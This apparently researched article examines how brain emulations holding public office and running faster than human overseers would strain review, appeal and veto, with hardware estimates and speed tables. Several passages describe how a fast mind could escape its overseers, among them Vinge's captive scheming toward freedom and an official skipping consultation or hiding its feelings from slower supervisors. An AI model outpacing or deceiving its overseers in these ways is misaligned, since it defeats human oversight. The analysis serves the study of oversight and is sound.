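# Fast Emulated Officials and Slow Human Overseers: Review, Appeal, Veto and Speed Limits

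## Emulated officials, subjective time and human oversight

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. An emulated official is an emulation that holds public office and can make binding decisions, such as granting a licence or ordering a payment. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so emulated officials are hypothetical. They interest students of government because a computer can run the same model slowly or quickly. At 100 times human speed, an emulated official would live through more than three months for each day lived by its biological overseers, the humans who may review, overturn or block its decisions.

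The difference in speed between emulated officials and human overseers affects every form of oversight. Proposed remedies include compulsory delays, limits on the emulation's speed, automatic halts and overseers who also run fast. No human emulation exists to observe, so the evidence comes from theoretical writing about emulations and from existing courts, legislatures, financial markets and computers.

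### What a brain emulation is

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation using a definition that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation matches the outputs of the thing it models, without necessarily reproducing the inner workings behind them. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent a plausible one. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. The distinction matters for public office because people who choose an official for her character expect that character to guide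 her in cases nobody foresaw, and a model of her recorded opinions gives them little reason to expect this.

Some projects with similar names fall outside the definition. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will need five years to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, which it will use to train an AI model. A model fitted to that many people is not a copy of any one of them, and functional MRI, one of the project's main methods, cannot resolve single neurons.

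No one has yet faithfully emulated even a fruit fly's brain. The startup Eon Systems claims to have connected a complete fly-brain emulation of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Its published brain model builds on a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which gave every neuron identical properties and scaled the strength of every connection by a single constant, tuned by trial and error. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reviewed similar fly demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains that a wiring diagram gives the number of connections between neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell.

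For humans the gap is far wider. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the nearest attempt came in 2024 from Fudan University in China, where researchers simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. They extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and covered about five minutes of brain activity. Schons guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s, but allows that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects it to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. Copying one person's memories and personality is a further and more speculative step. An emulated official depends on that step, because the case for putting an emulation in office rests on whose brain it is.

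Some people propose emulating trusted humans as a safer route to powerful AI because an emulation would probably inherit the motives of the person it copies, whereas the goals of other AI systems are hard to know. Humans also have long experience with one another, so they might understand an emulation better than an unfamiliar kind of machine and prevent more of its unintended behaviour. *Whole brain emulation*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives both reasons but also notes that human motives might not survive in so strange an environment, that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that emulations might exceed human abilities because their operators can copy them or speed them up. Speed also weakens the argument from trust because a trusted person earned her reputation while colleagues, auditors and courts could keep up with her.

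### Speed factor and subjective time

Calendar time is time as ordinary clocks measure it. Subjective time is time as the emulation lives it, and writers normally take it to be the amount of brain activity that the computer has simulated. Once the computer has worked through 24 hours' worth of that brain's activity, the emulation has lived a day, however long the work took. The speed factor, *s*, is the ratio of the two:

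*s* = subjective time ÷ calendar time

At *s* = 1 the emulation runs at human speed. At *s* = 100 the computer finishes a day of brain activity in 14.4 minutes. The measure does not show whether an emulation has experiences, a question that *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, treats as unsettled. Overseers do not need to resolve it, because what matters for oversight is how much deliberation the official can complete between the overseer's actions.

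The table converts calendar time into subjective time. It takes a night as 8 hours and a month as 30 days.

| Speed factor | One hour | One night | One day | One month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 10 | 10 hours | 3.3 days | 10 days | 10 months |
| *s* = 30 | 1.25 days | 10 days | 30 days | 2.5 years |
| *s* = 100 | 4.2 days | 33 days | 100 days | 8.2 years |
| *s* = 1,000 | 6 weeks | 11 months | 2.7 years | 82 years |

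"Subjective months in one day" implies a limited range of speeds. An emulation must run about 30 times faster than a human to experience one month per day, about 60 times faster for two months, and 365 times faster for twelve. A factor of 10 gives only ten days, and a factor of 1,000 gives years. Whether hardware could reach these speeds is a separate question.

These figures count every subjective hour, including sleep. In *The Age of Em*, a book on a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) suggests that emulated workers might work twelve hours per subjective day. At *s* = 100 that comes to 1,200 working hours in one calendar day, or thirty forty-hour weeks.

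An emulation can also change speed. Suppose an official runs at *s* = 1 for the sixteen hours a day when it meets people, and at *s* = 100 for the eight hours when they sleep. It lives 16 + 800 = 816 hours, or 34 days, in each calendar day. Overseers who dealt with it only in meetings would notice nothing unusual about its speed.

Copying an emulation is different from speeding it up. Ten copies at *s* = 10 together live 100 subjective hours per calendar hour, the same total as one emulation at *s* = 100. But each copy has only ten hours to follow its own train of thought, and the copies must spend some of that time sharing their conclusions.

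### Review, appeal and veto

Review is an overseer's examination of an official's decisions, before or after they take effect. For example, a city auditor might draw a sample of last quarter's building permits and check each one against the rules. This works because human officials issue few enough permits in three months for other people to sample sensibly, and any bad pattern the auditor finds is at most three months old. An emulated official running at *s* = 100 would experience almost 25 subjective years in the same quarter. The auditor would be reviewing most of a career's work, and the official would have had that long to settle into a mistaken habit.

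An appeal is a challenge to a decision by someone it affects, heard by another body. A homeowner who is refused permission to extend her house, for example, can appeal to a planning appeals board. The rules might give her thirty days to file, enough to read the letter, find a lawyer and collect the papers. The deadline doesn't depend on what the planning official does in the meantime, because a human official does only a month's work in a month. But an emulated official running at *s* = 100 would have more than eight subjective years in those thirty days to make further decisions that rely on the refusal, some of them hard to undo.

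A veto is the power to stop a decision outright, as when a mayor refuses to approve an ordinance the city council has passed. Vetoes usually have a deadline, say ten days, which protects the council from endless delay and still leaves the mayor time to think. This is fair as long as ten days give both sides about the same time to think. If the council runs at *s* = 100, it has 2.7 subjective years in those ten days to prepare a new draft for every objection the mayor could raise, while she is still reading the original.

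All three examples rest on the assumption that officials and overseers experience time at the same rate. Legislators had no reason to state it, because no human official could violate it. Human overseers already fall behind, because a large agency makes more decisions than any court could read. But an agency does this by hiring more people, and a thousand clerks who each work for a day have still had only a day to consider what their critics may do. A fast official would be able to make as many decisions and would also have more time to think.

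### Where the idea comes from

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a NASA symposium paper by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is an early statement of the problem. In it, Vinge disputed the engineer Eric Drexler's suggestion that people could confine a superhuman machine and safely examine its results. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that over a period of years the captive would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. He called a mind with human ability but greater speed "weak superhumanity", and added that running a dog's mind at high speed might never yield a human insight.

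The remark is a thought experiment, and Vinge did not say what the advice would be. Its numbers also need adjusting for an official. At a factor of one million, a subjective year passes in about 32 seconds, so the masters would have a few minutes to become suspicious. At *s* = 100, a subjective year takes about three and a half days and five years of scheming take eighteen days, long enough for alert humans to notice something and act. However, an official would be more dangerous than Vinge's captive in one respect, because it already holds the authority it would need to do harm and does not have to talk its way to freedom first.

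Hanson moved the subject from prisons to economies. He assumes that brain emulations, which he calls "ems", are cheap, and uses standard results from economics and other sciences to work out what would follow. In that world, the typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed and humans live on the margins. He expects strong central rulers to become more feasible, partly because leaders can run faster than the people they lead. He also considers elections in which votes count in proportion to speed, and thinks they could work, but only with intrusive monitoring. These forecasts are only as reliable as his assumptions. They also describe a society where most of a ruler's subjects and rivals are fast too, so they are an imperfect guide to one fast official among slow humans.

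Sandberg set out the general theory of such mismatches in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 paper about the consequences of ever faster computing. He starts by noting that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. Speed matters only when one process gains on another, and most when one is supposed to control the other. For example, a helmsman who reacts too late oversteers, and the boat sways back and forth. An empire loses a province if the province can raise an army before troops arrive from the capital.

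Sandberg distinguishes two gaps that open when computation outruns people. The "cybernetic gap" is between computation and control, where the machine acts faster than whoever is supposed to steer it can follow and respond. The "ethical gap" is between computation and the human world, and it makes setting the machine's goals hard. The auditor's problem with an emulated official's 25 years of permits is an example of the cybernetic gap. The ethical gap would remain even if the auditor had software that read every permit instantly, because residents would still have to decide what they wanted the planning office to achieve. Sandberg observes that the time people need to understand a new situation and deliberate about it stays on a human timescale.

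Sandberg also identifies factors that limit fast systems. No decision can rationally come before the information it needs, so an official waiting for a soil survey gains little from a high speed factor. Machinery responds slowly to fast controllers. The slowest participant sets the pace of any conversation, and Sandberg infers that this gives fast systems an incentive to talk mostly to one another and limit their contact with humans. The decisions that strain oversight most are therefore likely to be those that take effect through other computers, such as payments and electronic permissions.

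Sandberg writes about computers in general. When he asks whether governance could speed up, he assumes that human speed stays constant and expressly leaves aside the fast minds of Hanson's book. His account needs amending for emulated officials because humans set the goals of the machines he discusses, whereas an emulation starts with the goals of the person it copies, and voters influence those goals mainly by choosing the person. At *s* = 100, a four-year term lasts 400 subjective years. Hanson expects emulated minds to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, so an official could pass that point before voters could next replace it.

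## How fast an emulated person could run

An emulated official would live 400 years in a four-year term only if a computer could run a person at 100 times human speed. Hanson bases his typical speed of 1,000 times human speed on the physics of neurons and the economics of a world full of emulations. A 2026 estimate based on existing chips is about five times human speed. Much of the gap comes from the time the parts of a simulated brain would need to exchange signals.

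### How a simulation advances

A neuron adds up the signals it receives from other neurons through connections called synapses. When the total crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which reaches thousands of other neurons after a short delay. A simulation reproduces this in steps of simulated time, commonly a tenth of a millisecond each.

Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, describe four phases in simulating a spiking network. First, the computer updates every neuron's electrical state and notes whether it fired. Second, it gathers the spikes into compact lists. Third, it sends the lists to the processors that hold the receiving neurons. Finally, it looks up each affected synapse and schedules its effect for the moment when the spike would arrive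 in a real brain.

The speed factor is the length of the simulated step divided by the time the computer takes to complete it. A computer that needs a tenth of a millisecond for each step of that length runs the brain at human speed. Higher speeds leave less time:

| Speed factor | Time for each step | Distance light travels in that time |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1 | 100 microseconds | 30 km |
| *s* = 5 | 20 microseconds | 6 km |
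| *s* = 100 | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| *s* = 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m |

Engineers can divide the neurons among more chips, but the time steps must still run in order, because what a neuron does next depends on the spikes that have just reached it. Adding chips makes the updates faster, but it doesn't speed up the exchange of spikes and may slow it down.

### Hanson's argument for 1,000

Hanson begins his argument in *Scales*, his book's chapter on speed, by noting that nerve fibres carry signals at between 0.5 and 120 metres a second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light. A machine the size of a brain could therefore pass signals between its parts at least a million times faster than a brain does. Neurons also take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program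 could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 of these circuit cycles, it would run about a million times faster than the neuron.

The figure of 10,000 cycles is an illustration, not a measurement from a working program. Ordinary processors are also far slower than the fastest known circuit. The Graphcore chips that Schöfmann and colleagues used complete 1.85 billion cycles a second, or 37 million in 20 milliseconds. At 10,000 cycles per firing, that lowers the limit from a million to about 3,700, and reaching that limit would take dedicated processors for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Hanson acknowledges that expensive energy or cooling could also lower the limit.

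Because the brain's neurons all work at once, an engineer can double an emulation's speed by giving each processor half as many neurons and buying twice as many processors. Hanson concludes that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps a million times human speed. If so, an hour of an emulation's thought costs about the same at any speed in that range. A planning office that can afford 100 ordinary days of an emulated official's time could get them all in a single day for about the same money by renting a computer 100 times as large.

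If faster thought costs no more per hour, something else must determine how fast emulations run. One limit is distance. Hanson reckons that emulations can meet naturally in virtual reality when signals pass between them faster than they can react, so emulations at 1,000 times human speed must be within about 15 kilometres of each other. This matches a human reaction time of a tenth of a second, which shrinks to a tenth of a millisecond at *s* = 1,000, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. The same rule gives 150 kilometres at *s* = 100 and 15 metres at a million, so emulations running much faster than 1,000 times human speed could not hold a normal conversation across a city.

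Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double in size every few weeks. He thinks that emulations running slower than about 1,000 times human speed would see their jobs change before their careers ended. At that speed, a whole working life fits into a month. He expects managers to run fast, and in a later chapter, *Variations*, he places the common speed between 250 and 4,000 times human speed.

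Neither pressure would matter much for one emulated official in a country of ordinary humans, because the economy would not double every few weeks and most of the people the official dealt with would live at *s* = 1. Here Hanson's reasoning supports only the weaker claim that very high speeds are physically possible and need not make an hour of thought more expensive.

### The communication bottleneck

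Cost stays proportional only if each added processor does its share of the work without holding up the others. In practice, processors spend much of their time waiting. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) identifies the exchange of spikes between machines as the main bottleneck in large simulations of simple neurons, on both ordinary processors and graphics chips. Schons describes a similar problem inside each machine, the "memory wall", where chips spend most of their time moving data to and from memory.

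The messages are hard to send efficiently because they are small and go to many places. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the traffic in a simulation of a whole human brain on a Chinese supercomputer. The average message held 357 bytes, while network links typically work near full capacity only with packets of several thousand bytes. They calculated that a message of average size would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity.

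Two experiments show that Hanson's proportional rule holds over a range, which ends when each machine's share of the brain becomes too small. Schöfmann and colleagues simulated a patch of cortex, the brain's outer layer, at 22.7 times real time on four chips that keep all their memory beside the processors. With eight chips, proportional growth would have given about 45 times real time, but the speed fell to 15.6 at best. The patch had only 77,000 neurons, which left little work for the extra chips to share. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled their machines from 4,608 to 18,432, their much larger whole-brain simulation kept 94% of the ideal gain. A half-brain model on 18,432 machines kept only 71%, because each machine had too little calculation to fill the time it spent communicating.

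The 2026 estimate calculates where that might happen for a human emulation, assuming 170 trillion synapses and moderately detailed neurons. Calculating every synapse at every step would take about 200,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia graphics chip common in AI data centres. But a typical neuron fires only about once a second, so a program can save most of the arithmetic by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Memory then becomes the tighter limit, because the machine must store the state of every synapse even when it is inactive. That takes between 1 million and 3.5 million gigabytes, depending on how many weak synapses the model can omit. At 80 gigabytes per H100, that is roughly 10,000 to 40,000 chips.

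The speed depends on the number of chips. With 20,000 chips, each holds 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for the chips to exchange spikes. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. Ten times as many chips would cut the update to about 1.1 microseconds, but at 100 times human speed (*s* = 100) the whole step lasts only 1 microsecond. Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a single hop between machines on their network, which is also longer than that step.

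The estimate is informal, and a language model did much of the supporting arithmetic. Its least certain input is the time needed to deliver spikes among thousands of chips. It also assumes that all the chips must synchronise at every step, which is probably too strict. A spike that travels at 10 metres a second covers only a millimetre in a tenth of a millisecond, so a chip that simulates one region needs immediate updates only from the regions next to it. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, messages had an average of 76 steps before they took effect, though some had only one, and the program used the delay to send them early. A layout that kept close neighbours on the same chip could therefore exceed the limit of one message per step, though nobody has shown by how much.

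Hanson and the 2026 estimate differ mainly in the hardware they assume. Hanson imagines hardware specialised for emulation, perhaps decades from now, with cheap energy and an efficient program. The 2026 estimate assumes general-purpose chips with current connections between them, and sets the number of chips by the memory they hold. The two differ less on the first emulations, because *Variations* has these running near human speed, with an early move to much higher speeds.

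They also have different implications for cost. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's reasoning by comparing two emulations. If one runs twice as fast as the other, it needs about twice as much computing power but the same memory. Where memory is the main expense, as in the 2026 estimate, extra speed costs almost nothing. Renting 20,000 chips costs about $40,000 an hour whether the emulation runs at human speed or five times as fast, so an hour of its thought costs $40,000 at *s* = 1 and $8,000 at *s* = 5. A government that had paid for such a machine would have a strong financial reason to run its official at full speed.

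### Measured speeds

Researchers usually report the speed of existing simulations as a real-time factor, the computing time divided by the simulated time. This is the inverse of the speed factor. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, collected results for a standard test, a model of the circuitry beneath one square millimetre of cortex. The table converts some of their figures to speed factors and adds the 2026 Graphcore result and the whole-brain simulation from Fudan University that Schons describes.

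| Year | Hardware | Neurons | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, a computer designed for simulating neurons | 77,000 | 0.05 |
| 2018 | One Tesla V100 graphics chip | 77,000 | 0.54 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, with improved software | 77,000 | 1 |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 graphics card | 77,000 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 boards of reprogrammable chips | 77,000 | 20 |
| 2024 | About 14,000 graphics chips at Fudan | 86 billion | 0.008 |
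| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 77,000 | 22.7 |

The best speed on the small patch rose about 37-fold between 2018 and 2023, then by just over a tenth in the next three years. The four Graphcore chips are fast partly because each one holds only about 19,000 neurons. At that density a whole brain would need about 4.5 million chips, not counting any needed for the long-distance connections that the patch lacks.

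The Fudan simulation made the opposite trade, covering every neuron in the brain but running at 1/120th of human speed, so five minutes of activity took about ten hours to compute. Its neurons averaged 600 synapses each, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. Feng and colleagues simulated the same number of neurons with 100 trillion synapses, about twice the Fudan total. They judged their program by the rate of arithmetic it sustained and how efficiently it ran as they added machines, so their result is evidence about size but provides little evidence about speed.

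Another route is analog chips, which imitate neurons with electrical circuits instead of calculating them step by step. They can run small networks far faster than real time, but each chip holds relatively few connections. BrainScaleS-2, for example, has room for 131,072 synapses, or 256 for each neuron circuit, while neurons in the standard patch average 3,880. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the patch would need over 2,000 of these chips. At the same rate, 100 trillion synapses would need about 760 million.

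### From a network of neurons to a person

All these digital simulations use very simple neurons, and the standard test checks only whether the patch fires at realistic rates and in realistic patterns. Senk and colleagues report that one of the test's main measures, the correlation between neurons, does not change when researchers replace each synapse's strength with the average for its group. Neuroscientists generally think that memories depend on the strengths of particular synapses. A machine could therefore pass this part of the test at record speed without the details that would make the emulation a particular person.

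Some of the shortcuts that make large simulations practical would also not work for an emulated person. Feng and colleagues save memory by not storing synapses. Their program draws each neuron's connections from a random-number generator, then recreates them from the same starting number whenever the neuron fires again. Combined with a more compact index, this reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original in a test on a small part of the brain. The method works because the connections are random and never change. A particular person's connections are shaped by her life, so the computer would have to store them.

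An emulated person would also need plasticity, the changes in synapses through which brains learn. Feng and colleagues left it out because biologists do not yet know enough to model it across a whole brain. An emulated official without plasticity could work on a permit application for a few seconds or minutes but could not remember it the next day. The 2026 estimate includes plasticity and roughly doubles the memory per synapse to allow for it. Schons also considers hormones and some cells other than neurons necessary, and says that no existing model includes all the necessary parts. The measured speeds are therefore evidence of how quickly machines can pass spikes around a network, and an emulated person would probably run more slowly on the same hardware.

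A model that needs less computation might make up the difference. Some estimates of the arithmetic needed to match human thinking are about a thousand times lower than estimates for simulating the brain's biology. Engineers might train a smaller network to copy an emulation's behaviour and run that instead. However, the network would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because it would copy only the outputs.

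### Support for speeds of 5, 100 and 1,000

A speed factor of 5 is the best supported, since it comes from arithmetic about existing chips. It still assumes a scan of a particular brain and a working model of how that brain learns, and nobody has either. It is 600 times faster than the Fudan simulation, which used simpler neurons. An official at this speed would have the equivalent of 40 hours in a night, a full working week, and five months in a thirty-day appeal period.

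No simulation in the table reaches *s* = 100. Schöfmann and colleagues describe it as the speed that modellers aspire to for networks much smaller than a brain. A whole brain at that speed would probably need new hardware, with memory beside the processors and a layout that sends few urgent signals between machines. Energy use does not rule it out. The Graphcore chips used about 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to a synapse. If 100 trillion synapses each received one spike per second, an emulation would draw about 1.3 megawatts at human speed and 130 megawatts at *s* = 100. That speed is therefore a plausible extrapolation, useful for working out what overseers might face, but no one has shown that such an emulation can be built.

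The case for 1,000 times human speed rests on Hanson's forecast for a society of emulations and on physical limits that lie above that speed. Those limits are lower for a large machine. A data centre 150 metres across is about a thousand times wider than a brain, so signals would cross it only about 1,250 times faster than the quickest nerve fibres cross a brain. At the Graphcore chips' efficiency, the emulation would also draw 1.3 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, which would make it hard to hide. An official at this speed would need a far smaller and more efficient computer than any that now exists.

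## What extra thinking time does for an official, and to one

An official running at 100 times human speed would not finish its work 100 times sooner, because it would spend much of its time waiting for other people. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from a 1967 paper by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect. Amdahl was concerned with computers that have many processors, which speed up only the parts of a program that the processors can share. For an office, *p* can stand for the share of a task that consists of thinking, measured by how long a human official would take, and *s* for the speed factor:

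total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a planning decision takes a human official 100 hours. She spends 80 of them thinking and 20 waiting for a surveyor's measurements and the neighbours' comments, so *p* = 0.8. At *s* = 100 the thinking takes 48 minutes, but the surveyor and the neighbours still take 20 hours. The decision now takes 20.8 hours, about 4.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast official could make it only five times faster.

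| Share of thinking (*p*) | *s* = 5 | *s* = 100 | *s* = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The shares are illustrations. Drafting a regulation, planning a budget and writing out the reasons for a refusal are nearly all thinking once the official has the papers. Consulting residents, inspecting a site and finding out whether a new bus route attracts passengers are nearly all waiting. For a task with *p* = 0.8, a speed factor of 5 already gives more than half of the possible gain, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds almost nothing.

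Amdahl's law gives the time needed to finish one task, not the number of tasks an office can finish. While the planning official waits 20 hours for the surveyor, it has 2,000 subjective hours to fill, enough to do the thinking for 25 more applications. With enough applications, it could decide almost 100 times as many in a month as a human could, although each homeowner would get her answer only about five times sooner. The surveyors would then be unable to keep up.

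The official could also spend all 2,000 hours on the same application. The formula holds the amount of thought per task fixed, but a fast official can choose to think for longer and still finish early. Most of the benefits of speed, and some of the problems, come from this choice.

### Benefits of longer deliberation

Public officials often give poor reasons because they are short of time. If 300 residents object to a road scheme, a planner who spent two hours on each objection would need 15 working weeks, so the residents usually get a form letter. An emulated planner running at *s* = 100 could do the same 600 hours of work in six hours. Every resident could have an answer to her own objection the next morning, and the planner might learn from the two-hundredth objection that the road floods. Before a hearing, the planner could also prepare a reply to each question the audience was likely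 to ask, and change the scheme where it found no good reply.

The benefit is greatest in emergencies. Sandberg describes a conflict between fast decisions and the time that responsible judgement takes. For example, a drone pilot is the slowest part of a fast system, and gets the blame both for slowing it down and for decisions that turn out to be wrong. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, but only five between Islamabad and Delhi, which leaves almost no time to discuss whether a launch was an accident. An official at *s* = 100 would have more than eight hours to think in those five minutes. Human officials have to rely on instinct or on plans made in advance, but a fast official could ask whether the plan fits what is happening.

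In a post about emulation speeds on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds two advantages. First, an emulation can sleep and relax at high speed, so it is almost always on duty. At *s* = 100, eight hours of sleep take less than five minutes. Second, a fast emulation needs less coordination with others. Two officials who run housing and transport have to meet and explain themselves to each other, whereas one very fast official could do both jobs and know everything relevant to each. Hanson thinks it would be tempting to give the top thousand or more management roles in a large organisation to a single fast emulation. The disadvantages he lists are weaker skills in each job and time lost switching between them. In a government there would be another disadvantage, because a transport department that has to persuade a housing department will sometimes find out that it is wrong.

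Speed also helps an official negotiate, though the public benefits less clearly. Hanson argues that the more important a negotiation or argument is, the more one party can gain privately by out-thinking the other. Taxpayers share in that gain when the official bargains with a construction company over the price of a bridge, but they may lose when it bargains with the city council over its own powers. Hanson is describing negotiations between emulations, where the slower side could pay to run faster, which a human councillor cannot do.

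So there is a good case for speed in public office that doesn't depend on wanting to escape oversight. An official with more time can consider more alternatives, catch more of its own mistakes and explain itself better. Forcing it to work at human speed would mean later permits and more form letters, which would harm the people who need a quick answer from the government. The strength of this case depends on how many problems more thinking can solve.

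### Thinking without new information

One limit on the value of extra thinking time is Sandberg's rule that no decision can rationally come before the information it needs. Officials never have all the information, however, and Sandberg concludes that the real limit on the speed of a decision may be how much uncertainty is acceptable. Suppose an emulated official is deciding whether to evacuate a town, and river gauges report every 15 minutes. At *s* = 100 it has 25 hours to think between readings. It could use the first few hours to check the flood model and plan the evacuation routes, but after that it would be going over the same numbers. If a reading is consistent with both a flood and a faulty gauge, the official has to wait for the next reading or accept the risk of being wrong.

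Extra thought is more useful when the information has already arrived and people have misread it. In 2013, oil prices jumped after traders misread an Israeli military tweet recalling the Yom Kippur war of forty years earlier. Sandberg uses the episode to show that fast traders have no time to double-check. An emulated official might have recognised the anniversary by reading the tweet carefully, but it would have had to wait as long as anyone else for confirmation from the military.

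Other problems can only be solved by trying something. Sandberg distinguishes between problems that people solve by learning from experience and problems that need forethought. If a city wants to know whether smaller classes improve reading, it has to teach smaller classes for a year. In that year, an official could spend 100 subjective years developing theories about reading, and become very confident in one of them before the first test results came in.

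*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay by Gwern, considers what people could do in a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, where two people can live for a year while one day passes outside, a speed factor of 365. They cannot communicate with the outside world until the day is over. Gwern expected to find many uses for the room and found few. A researcher could not order a missing part or write to the author of a paper. She would also have nobody to tell her that her idea was wrong, and people are worse at criticising their own ideas than other people's. She could easily waste a month, or even the whole year, on an idea that doesn't work. A group might do better, but a closed group is prone to groupthink.

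Gwern then argues that emulations would escape most of these problems, and that sceptics about the value of speed wrongly imagine minds locked in the room. An emulation can use the internet, even if a page that loads in a second seems to take over six minutes. While it waits for one thing it can do another, or slow down if there is nothing else to do. It can also spend decades learning without growing old.

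The comparison suggests that criticism would become scarce, but not absent, for an official. If a colleague answers an email within an hour, a reply reaches an official at *s* = 100 after about four subjective days. If she answers the next morning, it takes more than two months. By then the official may have built a long plan on an assumption that her reply corrects. It could ask a copy of itself for criticism and hear back at once, but the copy would have the same education and blind spots.

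The official would therefore have a reason to ask people less often. Sandberg notes that wasted time matters more when a process speeds up, because more could have been done in it. A human planner waits a month for a thirty-day public consultation, and she has other work to do in the meantime. An official at *s* = 100 would wait more than eight subjective years before it could finish the plan. Sandberg worries that governments will come to prefer routines that computers can speed up over slow, messy ones. An emulated official is a person and could handle the messy ones, but it would face the same temptation, and it would have plenty of time to think of reasons to skip the consultation.

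### Conversation across a speed gap

People usually speak at about 150 words a minute. An official at *s* = 100 would hear one word every 40 subjective seconds, so a ten-second question would last almost 17 subjective minutes. If the official gave a ten-second answer at its own speed, the questioner would hear a tenth of a second of noise. Software could record the question and play the answer back slowly so that each side could understand the other, but a half-hour meeting would still last 50 hours for the official. It would probably do other work between sentences and give the human a small part of its attention.

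Hanson notes that two emulations of different speeds can talk naturally if the slower one moves temporarily to faster hardware. A biological human can't do this, so the official must slow down to *s* = 1 for an ordinary conversation with one. An official that normally runs at *s* = 100 loses 99 subjective hours of thinking for each hour in a meeting, and if it spends six hours a day with people, it gives up about a quarter of its thinking time. Hanson expects emulations who often talk to humans to run at near human speed. By that reasoning, a mayor who spends most of the day with residents would have little use for *s* = 100, and the fastest officials would be those who rarely meet the public.

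Slowing down makes the conversation possible but not necessarily equal. If the computer can change speed quickly, the official could listen at human speed and then think at *s* = 100 whenever the other person paused. A two-second pause would give it more than three minutes, and sixty such pauses in an hour would give it over three hours to plan what to say. The councillor it was meeting would notice only that it was very well prepared. Hanson thinks that short bursts of speed might be cheap if the hardware can absorb the extra heat, so a rule that officials must meet people at human speed would have to cover the pauses too.

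Speed would also affect how much each side could learn about the other. Hanson expects that when emulations of different speeds meet, the slower one will be easier to read, because the faster one has time to manage its expression and wording. He adds that bosses in a firm of emulations would probably hide their feelings while their subordinates showed theirs. Public oversight, however, depends on the faster side, the officials, being open to the people who supervise them.

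### The subjective length of a term

Gwern's point that emulations do not grow old matters most over long periods, and an official's term would be very long in subjective time. The table gives the subjective length of a four-year term, and of the time between annual reviews, at different speeds. The last column gives the calendar time between meetings if overseers see the official once every subjective year.

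| Speed factor | Four-year term | Between annual reviews | One subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 5 | 20 years | 5 years | 73 days |
| *s* = 30 | 120 years | 30 years | 12 days |
| *s* = 100 | 400 years | 100 years | 3.7 days |
| *s* = 1,000 | 4,000 years | 1,000 years | 8.8 hours |

An official who ran at *s* = 100 only while people slept would experience 136 years in a four-year term. One who ran at *s* = 100 all the time and met councillors every Monday would experience almost two years between meetings, and would need notes to remember what they had agreed. If it had dinner with its husband or wife every evening, the dinners would be more than three months apart for it. People who agree to serve for four years might not understand how much time they would experience.

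The introduction to *The Age of Em* estimates that emulated workers would be most productive at a subjective age between 50 and a few centuries, depending on the job. After that they would become less flexible, and would have to end or retire to a much slower speed. In Hanson's world the market forces them out because younger emulations do the work better, but an elected official faces no such competition between elections.

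Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible because of how complex systems adapt, not because cells wear out. In a post on decay on Overcoming Bias, he says that such systems adapt by changing many connected parts at once, and that nobody can later replace just one old part. Software becomes harder to modify, firms and empires become set in their ways, and human intelligence changes from "fluid", the ability to solve new problems, to "crystallised", the use of what one already knows. He gives one exception, generalist species, which have kept adapting for eons. He calls the figure of a few subjective centuries a guess.

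The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagreed with the general idea, and Hanson quotes him at length in *Why Does Software Rot?*. Lemire's example was the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that began on personal computers in the early 1990s and now runs on phones and much of the internet. Programmers have rewritten and extended the kernel for decades, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than it was. Hanson replied that such systems last because their basic architecture suits the problem and stays the same while programmers add content to it. He added that people start again when a problem needs a different architecture.

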